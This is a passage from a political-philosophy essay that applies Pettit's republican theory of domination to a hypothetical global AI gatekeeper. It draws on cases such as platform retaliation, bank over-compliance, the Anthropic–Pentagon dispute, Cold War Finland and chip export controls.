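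Unlike today's AI employees, those engineers would also have nowhere else to go. An OpenAI researcher who falls out with management may find a job at Anthropic or Google. Scientists of Chinese origin who no longer felt safe in the United States could move to China, and some grantees could look for private money, though there was seldom enough of it. A single global gatekeeper would remove this protection almost completely, because any new employer or country would also need the gatekeeper's tolerance.

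Tenure would survive, but it seems to reduce self-censorship less than one might expect. Among China scholars, 21% of assistant professors had dropped a project because it was sensitive, compared with 14% of full professors, who had had longer careers in which to do so. By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that senior scientists were more likely than junior ones to want to avoid federal grants. Kempner found no clear difference, though her sample was small. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones. Tenure also protects only a professor's salary, not the computing time their experiments require.

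Legal protection would depend on whether any court could bind the gatekeeper. National laws might still stop a university from dismissing a critic, but they could not make the gatekeeper restore that person's access. The select agent rules and the proposed safe harbours limit what the gatekeeper itself may do, so they could not bind a gatekeeper with unchecked power.

Researchers can also protect themselves by choosing work that needs nobody's permission. Greitens and Truex's respondents advised younger colleagues to use sources from outside mainland China and to collect data from the internet, so that losing access to one archive would not end a project. AI researchers could work on theory or on models they had already downloaded. This would allow some independent research to continue, but the downloaded models would fall further behind the gatekeeper's every year, and the gatekeeper's newest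 systems are the ones that most need outside criticism.

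## Firms that depend on a supplier or regulator for AI

Companies have defences that a researcher lacks. They can hire lawyers, buy from several suppliers and keep cash in reserve, and they may even profit from a gatekeeper's favour if a competitor loses its licence. In one respect, though, they are easier to frighten. A researcher can choose to risk a career for a principle, while directors who defied the gatekeeper would be risking their shareholders' money and their employees' jobs. (As with the eyeball test, any domination of the company matters for what it does to these people.)

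### Lobbying or deference?

Much of what looks like deference from a company may be ordinary business. Suppose the mid-sized company spends 4 units sponsoring the gatekeeper's annual conference. It might hope to raise its chance of winning a contract worth 60 units by 10 percentage points, a gain of 6 units. Or it might believe that sponsorship will cut its risk of losing access to the models, which is worth 500 units, from 2% to 1%, a gain of 5 units. Someone who saw only the company's accounts couldn't tell which motive it had.

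A company might sponsor the conference to win a contract from the gatekeeper or to avoid being cut off. If the gatekeeper could still award contracts but could no longer cut anyone off, only the companies that feared being cut off would stop sponsoring. Deference results from domination to the extent that it would end if the gatekeeper lost its power to punish.

Nobody can usually run that experiment, but some facts about a company's conduct bear on it:

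- whether it is protecting something it already relies on or seeking something new;
- whether it says one thing in public and another when it can speak anonymously;
- whether it gives way on matters unrelated to the deal, such as dropping a safety complaint during talks about price;
- whether it behaves differently once a court or a new supplier offers it protection.

None of these is conclusive. Companies also keep complaints private to stay on good terms with customers they don't fear, and a company that wants tougher rules for its supplier has a motive to exaggerate its fear. Even the pursuit of a new contract can result partly from domination, as it does for the researcher who flatters the gatekeeper in the hope of a job.

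### Sellers, app developers and the big platforms

*Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, describes Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google as gatekeepers that control other businesses' access to customers. The subcommittee's staff interviewed more than 240 people, including former employees of the platforms and people from businesses that deal with them. Businesses said they accepted harmful terms as "the cost of doing business" because they had no alternative. The report cites a survey suggesting that about 850,000 sellers, 37% of those active on Amazon, had no other source of income.

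Testimony about fear is more relevant than high fees, which show that the platforms had bargaining power but not necessarily that sellers deferred to them. A lawyer for app developers told the subcommittee that the developers "fear retaliation by Apple" and worried that someone was monitoring their private communications. *Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes this passage as an example of sinister claims with no real evidence.

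That objection has some force. The lawyer was speaking for clients with an interest in weakening Apple, and the testimony doesn't show how many developers felt this way. A newsletter that appears to come from the Open Markets Institute said the same report showed that even large corporations dare not speak out, but the institute campaigns against monopolies, so it is hardly neutral either. Still, people who fear retaliation will seldom say so under their own names, so critics can't reasonably demand named witnesses.

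Some businesses did criticise the platforms openly, including Sonos, PopSockets, Tile and Basecamp, whose executives spoke at a public hearing in Colorado in January 2020. Tile did so even though it depended heavily on Apple, since its tracking devices worked through an app on Apple's phones. The four companies also had something to gain, because they wanted Congress to act against the platforms. The testimony as a whole makes it likely that some businesses kept quiet out of fear, but it doesn't show how common this was.

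The European Union's Digital Markets Act addresses the same worry. It forbids designated gatekeepers from preventing business users, directly or indirectly, from taking complaints about unlawful conduct to public authorities or courts. Gatekeepers also may not worsen service for users who exercise their rights under the Act. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

In March 2024, Apple closed the developer account of a Swedish subsidiary of Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. According to correspondence that Epic published, Apple said it could not trust Epic and mentioned the Epic chief executive's public criticism of Apple's plans for complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. Apple also relied on an American court ruling that it could close Epic's accounts at its sole discretion. The European Commission asked for an explanation, and Apple restored the account within days.

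Epic has fought Apple in court for years, so it is a poor example of deference, but the case shows that a regulator can quickly reverse an open act of retaliation. It would be much harder to prove that a platform had moved a critic's product down its search results or taken an extra week to approve an update, so a cautious developer might not feel safe even under the Act.

### Banks that refuse lawful customers

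Financial sanctions provide better measurements of how firms behave when one power controls something they can't do without. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, and losing access to dollars would ruin almost any large bank. The US Treasury can also fine a bank for an unintentional breach. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

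Many banks have reacted by *over-complying*, which means refusing business that the sanctions allow. Suppose a charity that delivers food in Syria brings its bank a profit of $2,000 a year. If the bank sees even a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $1 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $10,000 a year, which exceeds the profit. The bank may therefore close the account even if it believes the charity is almost certainly honest. This is another case of Schauer's deterrence by mistake, except that the bank is deterred and the charity loses the service.

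*Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), by Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall, measured part of the effect by surveying American charities working abroad. About two-thirds had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, while about 6% had lost an account. Over-compliance was a costly nuisance for most charities but didn't shut them out of banking completely, though a delayed transfer can be serious if the money is for medicine.

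Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar found a broader retreat in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020). Correspondent banks handle payments for banks in other countries. Their number fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. They withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit finance. Sanctions can't account for all of this, because banks were also reacting to rules against money laundering and to low profits in small markets.

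Official reassurance has had limited success. The United States exempts food and medicine from its sanctions on Iran, for example, but many banks have still refused to handle payments for them. A gatekeeper's list of permitted AI projects might do just as little to reassure companies.

The banks would behave differently if the possible penalties were smaller, so they are acting out of fear rather than lobbying. Their behaviour is weaker evidence about domination, because a strict law with unclear boundaries and heavy fines could produce the same refusals even under close court supervision. The mid-sized company might similarly stay on good terms with the gatekeeper by dropping its own riskier customers, such as a hospital that wanted to test the models for dangerous errors. The hospital would then lose access even though the gatekeeper had made no decision about it.

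### Customers that lost their AI models

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, with less than five days' notice. The cutoff came amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

No court or regulator stopped Anthropic, but competition limited the damage. Windsurf complained in public, bought some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after the OpenAI deal collapsed and another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. The dispute was commercial, and neither side visibly flattered the other. If a start-up had quietly turned down an offer from OpenAI because it wanted to protect its supply of Claude, that would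 have been deference, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI, which Anthropic said had broken its terms of service through the actions of its staff. OpenAI replied that it respected the decision but found it disappointing, since OpenAI's models remained available to Anthropic. The reply was polite, but OpenAI had little to fear because it could run its products on its own models. The following month Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they were based. Those companies could still use Chinese models or American ones that anyone could download.

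In each of these cases, a supplier held serious power over its customers, and nobody could compel it to explain itself. Anthropic's use of that power did less harm than a global gatekeeper's would because Anthropic had rivals. Under a gatekeeper, a customer in Windsurf's position could still complain, but it would have no alternative such as Gemini to offer its users.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

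Developers in turn depend on governments for contracts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The next month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models for a dollar, and Google charged 47 cents. The low prices look like ordinary competition for a big customer, since companies often sell cheaply to win new users. Changes to the models' political answers would suggest deference more strongly, though they would be hard to distinguish from an honest attempt at neutrality.

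The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) was far more hostile. The department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

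According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on non-military work.

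The supply chain risk label was meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied it to an American company.

Anthropic's lawyer later argued that a government that disliked the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Republican theorists can likewise distinguish declining to buy from interference, because a customer who stops buying leaves the supplier free to sell to everyone else. Hegseth's order attached a penalty to other companies' dealings with Anthropic, which is interference by Pettit's definition.

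### What the courts stopped

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later, and in August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for protected speech. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate label applied under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's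 support for regulating AI. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work.

The courts blocked the wide boycott and let a narrower exclusion stand. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. That seems overstated, since the secretary had to act under a statute and defend his reasons to judges. But a court that readily accepts the government's account of a security risk is a weak check, and contractors have reason to notice. In November, Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's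 Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The government's supporters make the same complaint about the state's dependence on its AI supplier. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is nearly the republican argument about unused power. The appeals court's majority took the worry seriously, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

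Judge Lin, however, found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, or see what the department used it for. By the end of the case, the government's main argument was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. If Lin is right, Anthropic had much less power over military operations than the government had over Anthropic, because the department could test each new version and refuse to install it.

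### How the companies behaved

Anthropic's tone was often deferential. In January, Amodei wrote to the department that he had "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that after the victory in California, the company said it wanted to work productively with the government. The company also briefed officials on its new Mythos model and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. This could be courtesy, salesmanship or an attempt to placate a customer that could harm it.

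But Anthropic did not drop the two restrictions, even though it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". Judge Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the worst of the harm. The injunction explains why Anthropic could keep speaking after March. It doesn't fully explain why the company refused in February, before any court had acted, although Amodei knew then that it could go to court.

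Other companies were more nervous. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them apparently worried about what might happen to companies associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, but it may simply have been obeying the president's order, which covered all agencies. The customers' questions are better evidence of fear, though customers who ask whether it is safe to stay haven't necessarily left.

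In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations told the appeals court that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. Lobbying through an association is normal, but a frightened company would also do it, because no single member has to put its name to the criticism.

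By 20 April, some small companies and investors had filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, as had employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Neither OpenAI nor Google had filed its own brief there. They might have feared the government, but they also competed with Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Their decision not to file is therefore weak evidence of deference.

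Companies also did not compete to please the government in court. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. If contractors had been behaving like Tiberius's senators, we might have expected at least one to file a brief too.

Companies that never objected publicly may matter most. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. Some may have agreed with the department, some may not have cared, and others may have kept their objections to themselves. The dispute is good evidence that a company with other customers and access to courts can resist a very powerful customer, but it is much weaker evidence about companies that gave in before any dispute began.

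### A company with nowhere else to go

The gatekeeper's mid-sized customer has neither of Anthropic's advantages. Bargaining theory gives a rough idea of what those advantages are worth. Suppose supplying the company costs the gatekeeper nothing, and the two sides split the gains from a deal equally. Suppose also that access is worth 500 units to the company, and that a rival's models, if there were a rival, would be worth 450 net of their price.

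| Company's alternative if talks fail | What a deal adds | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| A rival supplier, worth 450 | 50 | 25 |
| A court that enforces access at a price of 40, worth 460 | 0 | 40 |
| Nothing | 500 | 250 |

A benevolent gatekeeper might charge only 25 anyway. The company would then be 225 units better off than it could have secured by bargaining, and would have a strong reason to remain agreeable. It could return the favour by offering praise or data, or by withdrawing its complaint about the inspection rule, and an observer would see a satisfied customer on generous terms.

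Good lawyers would be little help to a firm with no one to appeal to. Cash would only keep it running while it looked for another supplier or waited for a judgment. Even an independent court would help only if it ruled quickly. Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction in California and 200 days for the adverse ruling in Washington. A company that could survive three months without its AI models would have outlasted the first wait but not the second.

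Customers who join forces can still lose far more by leaving than the gatekeeper does. If a thousand companies each paid 25 units and all left in protest at the treatment of one of them, the gatekeeper would lose 25,000 units. The companies would lose 475 each, or 475,000 in total, 19 times as much. The threat would work only if the gatekeeper badly needed the money or couldn't bear the embarrassment.

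The company would still have some influence over particular decisions for as long as the gatekeeper needed its help. Its engineers might know of a flaw that the gatekeeper wanted to fix, or it might run a service that the gatekeeper would find awkward to interrupt. Without such leverage, it would have to ask its own government to intervene, and that government might also need the gatekeeper's chips.

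## States that depend on another power for AI

A government that asked the gatekeeper to restore a local company's models would be pleading with its own AI supplier. Ministers in the small state would have to worry about keeping benefit payments and hospital appointments running, as well as about the company. Whether this should trouble anyone else depends on what is bad about a people living under an outsider's power.

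### Peoples without masters

Pettit assumes that the world will remain divided into states. He wants every people to control its own state, and no people to be at the mercy of an outside body. His examples include stronger states, churches, terrorist networks, multinational corporations and agencies such as the International Monetary Fund. A corporation could dominate a people, for example, by letting it be known that it will move its jobs abroad unless the government cuts corporation tax. A global gatekeeper could therefore dominate a people whether it was a company, a government or an alliance.

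Pettit's *sovereign liberties* are for peoples what basic liberties are for individuals. They are the choices that every people could make alongside every other, and that an international order should protect. Setting a tax or running a health service is presumably one of them, but invading a neighbour isn't. States would have to settle the list through long argument and compromise. A treaty that restricts a government need not dominate its people if they have endorsed the restriction. This would apply to a small state that signed a ban on training frontier AI models, but not to one that had the ban imposed on it.

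Pettit proposes the *straight talk test* to judge how much protection is enough. Peoples pass it if their representatives can deal plainly and squarely with one another and with bodies that aren't states. Hard bargaining is fine, but nobody should have to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and nobody should be entitled to talk like a master. He admits that this is less vivid than the eyeball test. Another problem is that diplomats are polite as part of their job, so an ambassador's flowery letter proves very little, and it is more sensible to consider whether the ambassador could safely have written a blunt one.

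Few weak states would pass the eyeball test today. In *Falling Short When It Comes to Freedom*, Reidy (2016) reports Pettit's complaint that the United Nations restricts smaller nations by giving greater authority to those on the Security Council. Pettit also worries that a single benefactor state could make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill, so he wants aid to come from several states acting together. A gatekeeper that gave a poor country free computing time would be this kind of benefactor.

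Pettit's corporation drops a hint, which an official could report or leak. Skinner's investor is harder to catch because it gets low taxes from a poor country without asking, and a favour that nobody requested looks like ordinary policy. Skinner told Biały that powerful states get what they want in the same way.

### When the government is already a master

Outside power over a state takes control away from its citizens, but the citizens of a dictatorship seem to have none to lose.

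Pettit is reluctant to protect such states. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, quotes his view that treating the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal "would be madness", since it could license mass murder. He holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, but he extends the claim only to states that represent their people. (A state can qualify without being fully democratic, as long as it isn't oppressive.)

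Gädeke replies that people under a dictatorship still have a power worth protecting. Together they could take over the government's institutions and remake them, even though they don't control its decisions. She imagines a small country, A, which has a brutal dictator and a far stronger neighbour, B. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state, but they can carry out only the parts of their plan that B tolerates. So even while the dictator ruled, B had power over both him and anyone who might replace him.

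This seems right, and it means that even people who control nothing have something to lose. A gatekeeper that could switch off public services under a dictator could also do so under an elected successor.

Outsiders might still be justified in putting pressure on dictators. Cutting off the AI models used by a secret police force might protect far more people than it harmed. Gädeke answers that domination is a continuing relationship, so the good results of one intervention can't justify a standing power to intervene at will. That is a fair reply to someone who cites a single success. But while a dictator is killing people, his subjects might reasonably want somebody to have that standing power. Gädeke shows that they would lose something by it, but not how much.

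She also describes how a group can become servile collectively. A government might give up a plan for free health care because it expects powerful outsiders to object. This can happen without any citizen feeling inferior, though nurses and people with chronic illnesses would have to live with the result.

### What Finland left unsaid

Finland during the Cold War is the best-known case of a state censoring itself. A 1948 treaty required Finland to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Finland kept its elections, army and market economy. West German conservatives later popularised the word "Finlandization" as a term of abuse for accommodating a powerful neighbour.

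According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a historical essay, Finland was officially silent when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Time's *Pressures and profits of a special relationship with the Soviets* noted that Finnish diplomats were silent when the UN condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1970s a leading Helsinki publisher decided not to translate Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*. In 1963 it had published an earlier book of his, with a cover that had one letter made of barbed wire. Finland's treaty with the Soviet Union hadn't changed between the two decisions, so dependence alone can't explain why the firm became more cautious.

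Finns often deferred to the Soviet Union more than it required. When they did set limits, according to the essay, the Soviets backed down. Finland turned down proposals for joint military exercises in 1974 and 1978. In 1985 the Soviet ambassador and the Finnish president both tried and failed to stop a publisher from releasing the diaries of Juho Paasikivi, a former president who had written bitterly about the Soviet Union in private. Moscow protested, but nothing further happened. The Finns were in much the same position as companies that overestimate the risk of criticising the gatekeeper and, because they keep quiet, never discover their mistake.

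The diaries are weaker evidence about the 1970s, when a similar book might have caused more trouble. Soviet protests sometimes worked. In 1958 President Urho Kekkonen gave in to them, dissolved a government he himself disliked, and formed one that Moscow approved. From 1949 to 1951, Paasikivi had kept a government that Moscow disliked. The two presidents behaved differently in roughly the same predicament, which counts against Skinner's view that subservience is inevitable.

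Kekkonen had a personal reason to accommodate Moscow, because Finns came to regard him as the only leader the Soviets trusted. Politicians, journalists and business people competed for his approval as well as Moscow's. In Migrant Tales' *Cold War journalism in Finland*, one journalist recalls that an official at the Finnish foreign ministry threatened to blacklist him for writing negative things about the Soviet Union. A dependent state can therefore make its citizens dependent too, with the help of people who benefit from managing the relationship.

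Some people defended the silence. Western governments condemned the invasions of 1956 and 1968 but saved nobody, while Finland used its room for manoeuvre to secure a trade agreement with Western Europe and build a welfare state. The Soviet embassy's press department monitored Finnish newspapers, but according to a study by Esko Salminen, reviewed in English Phrasings' *The Silent Estate?*, many editors censored themselves to *preserve* press freedom. This strategic deference may have worked.

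It is less clear whether Finns became servile. Max Jakobson, a Finnish diplomat and historian, thought ordinary people were fairly immune. But *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* describes a stronger effect on the generation that grew up after the war. In the 1970s the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939 gradually became taboo, and schoolbooks came to reflect the approved history. This fits the idea that sincere deference develops from one generation to the next.

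The essay relies on individual episodes, so it can't show how common any of this was. The Finns also had better reasons for caution than the gatekeeper's dependents would have, because they had fought two wars against the Soviet Union within living memory and the gatekeeper hasn't invaded anyone.

### Votes and American aid

UN votes are easier to count than the times a government stays silent. They also help distinguish deference from ordinary bargaining, because governments sometimes trade their support for something in return.

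Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members are elected and serve for two years. A country's need for aid doesn't suddenly change when it joins, but its vote becomes more valuable. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it was on the council and fell back soon after it left. The increase was largest in years when the council was dealing with major events. This is strong evidence that the United States was paying for something, but the study measured aid and not votes, so it doesn't show that anyone voted differently.

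*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) uses data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. Countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often, especially if the aid consisted of grants or general budget support. The study found no comparable pattern for other large Western donors. Money that a government can spend freely is a more attractive bribe than a project such as a dam, so the difference between types of aid supports the idea that aid bought votes. But a donor might also give its least restricted aid to its closest allies, which would have voted with it anyway.

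By Pettit's account, selling a vote for new aid isn't a sign of domination, because the government can refuse the offer, but this changes once the country relies on the money. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive "no" he ever cast, and the United States soon cut off about $70 million in aid. Other governments could see, without being threatened themselves, that they might lose aid if they voted against the United States.

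Even an open threat can fail. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that supported a General Assembly resolution criticising his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. Egypt, Jordan and Afghanistan all voted for it, though they received a great deal of American aid. The size of the majority gave them some protection, and their own citizens would have been furious at any other vote. Some governments may have abstained because of the threat, but the vote count isn't enough to tell how many.

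### The price of meeting the Dalai Lama

China has often warned foreign leaders against meeting the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. In *Paying a Visit* (2013), Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann tested whether countries whose leaders met him anyway exported less to China. They compared exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008, controlling for other influences on trade, such as the size of each economy. Exports fell after he met a head of state or government, mainly because China bought less machinery and transport equipment. An earlier version of the paper put the average loss at 8.1% or 16.9%, depending on the method.

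The loss of trade from meeting the Dalai Lama appeared only once Hu Jintao became China's leader in 2002, and it disappeared by the second year after a meeting. Leaders who cared little about trade with China might be more willing to meet the Dalai Lama, so Fuchs and Klann predicted meetings from his travel patterns and the number of Tibet support groups in each country, and still found a loss.

The study measures the punishment of dissent. It can't show how many leaders were deterred, because a leader who declined a meeting lost no trade and looks the same in the data as one who never considered it. Leaders with the most to lose were presumably the most likely to decline, so the average loss among those who did meet may be smaller than the losses feared by those who declined.

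Norway became quieter about China after China punished it over the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Committee, which the government doesn't control, awarded the prize that October to the imprisoned Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, and China froze relations. *Too Big to Fault?* (Kolstad, 2020) estimates that the dispute cost Norway between $780 million and $1.3 billion in exports from 2011 to 2013. When the Dalai Lama visited Oslo in 2014, Norwegian ministers declined to meet him. The two governments restored normal relations in December 2016 with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

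Norway is rich, belongs to NATO and sells most of its exports to countries other than China. If it still couldn't speak frankly to China about Tibet, a state with a single supplier of chips could hardly expect to speak frankly to that supplier.

| Conduct | Example | What the stronger power did first | If it could no longer punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling support | Votes in return for new American aid | Offered money | Would probably continue |
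| Giving way after punishment | Norway's promise of 2016 | Froze relations | Would probably stop |
| Deferring unasked | Finnish publishers in the 1970s | Often nothing specific | Might continue for a while out of habit |

### Who may buy chips

American control over advanced AI chips is the closest parallel to the gatekeeper's power over states. American companies design the best chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended the controls worldwide.

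| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | More than 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country until 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Practically none |

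A government in the middle group could double its allowance by signing an agreement to align its export and security rules with American ones.

It also divided the European Union by placing 17 of the 27 members in the middle group. The European Commission publicly expressed concern and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland also objected, and both responses were fairly direct by diplomatic standards.

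The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Complaints from Nvidia and other American companies probably influenced the decision more than those from the Polish government.

The United States kept the power to refuse chips after the rule ended. It began to negotiate access with individual governments, and in November 2025 it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026 it agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful chip. The dispute over China continued in late November 2026, when Dario Amodei called for strong export controls.

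Republican theorists might prefer the published caps to individual deals. The middle group had no say in the caps, and Washington could have changed them, but a minister could at least work out how many chips the country would get. When access depends on a deal, the minister also has to wonder which speeches and votes might spoil it.

### How governments responded

The UAE provides the best evidence that fear of losing chips changed a dependent's alliances. The country's national security adviser chairs its leading AI company, G42. In December 2023 G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both the American and Chinese sides. G42 removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 was unusually open about its reason, but it also benefited greatly from the choice, so it acted partly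 for gain. The UAE itself kept its options open, joining the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in January 2024.

Malaysia comes closest to showing that this dependence affects what a government says. On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 Ascend processors for a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation, and the trade ministry said that the project wasn't the government's. She may have made a mistake about a private project. Still, the timing suggests nervousness about the American warning, and such a broad warning encourages the same over-caution as financial sanctions do.

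Ukraine's tone changed much more starkly after it lost access to American weapons and intelligence. At a meeting in the White House on 28 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance demanded to know whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had said thank you. On 3 March the United States suspended military aid. The next day Zelensky called the meeting regrettable and said he was ready to work under President Trump's "strong leadership". The United States also suspended intelligence sharing, and restored both on 11 March after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. This was an unusually clear failure of the straight talk test, because the United States demanded gratitude and Ukraine had to supply it. But Ukraine was fighting for survival, and a country that was only short of chips might not put up with the same humiliation.

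Votes on AI show no sign of similar pressure. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the United States and another led by China, both without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Most of America's allies, including many that rely on its chips, voted in favour. They may have judged, correctly, that doing so would not put their supply of chips at risk.

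Many governments have also tried to depend less on foreign suppliers. The European Commission set out to raise 20 billion euros for very large AI computing centres, and India subsidised computing time for its researchers and start-ups. Swiss public institutions released an open language model, Apertus, in September 2025. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme released a regional language model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, having built earlier versions on American models. These projects give governments more choice of models, but most do not remove the more basic dependence on imported chips. Apertus, for instance, was trained on Nvidia hardware.

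Nobody seems to have studied chips in the way that researchers have studied aid and trade. The January 2025 rule makes such a study possible, because it treated ten EU members as close partners and the other 17 as outsiders. A researcher could compare how ministers in the two groups talked about American AI policy before the rule, while it was in force and afterwards. The rule lasted only four months, and a dispute over tariffs began at about the same time, so a small effect would be easy to miss. For now, the claim that fear of losing AI changes how governments speak or vote rests on a few suggestive cases and on how governments have acted to secure aid and trade.

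### The small state today

A small state that can deal with several powers has some room to speak frankly. It can complain to Washington about chip policy, as Poland did, and look for Chinese chips or European computing time if the reply is unfriendly. Finland did something similar when it ordered its first commercial nuclear reactors from the Soviet Union and the next two from Sweden, and when it balanced its trade agreement with Western Europe by signing one with the Soviet bloc.

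Rivalry also has drawbacks for the state in the middle. Either power may demand that it shun the other, as happened with G42, and a minister who can speak freely about American tariffs may have to be careful about Huawei. Today the state would probably pass the straight talk test on some subjects and fail it on others, depending on how much each power cared about the subject and how good the alternatives were.

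A state that has already bought its chips has more time to respond to a cutoff than one that uses a foreign company's models over the internet, which could become unavailable in an afternoon. Suppose the first state's public services need 50% more computing every year and its supplier refuses to sell it more chips. The existing chips would meet about 67% of its needs after a year, 44% after two years and 30% after three. The shortage would be painful, but a competent government might find another supplier before the services collapsed.

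### The small state under one gatekeeper

Under the gatekeeper, extra time would help much less, because the state would have no other supplier to find. It could only ration what it had and hope that the gatekeeper relented.

The government that had promised its voters a tax on the gatekeeper would face a choice similar to Canada's in June 2025, when President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies. Two days later Canada gave in to this open threat from its largest customer and dropped the tax, even though it could try to sell more elsewhere. The small state would have no other AI supplier to turn to, and its finance minister might drop the tax before the gatekeeper had heard of it.

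The state therefore fails the straight talk test. It would fail even if the gatekeeper were friendly and asked for candid advice, because the minister would still have no alternative if the gatekeeper stopped being friendly. It would also fail if the minister wanted only the chips the country already receives.

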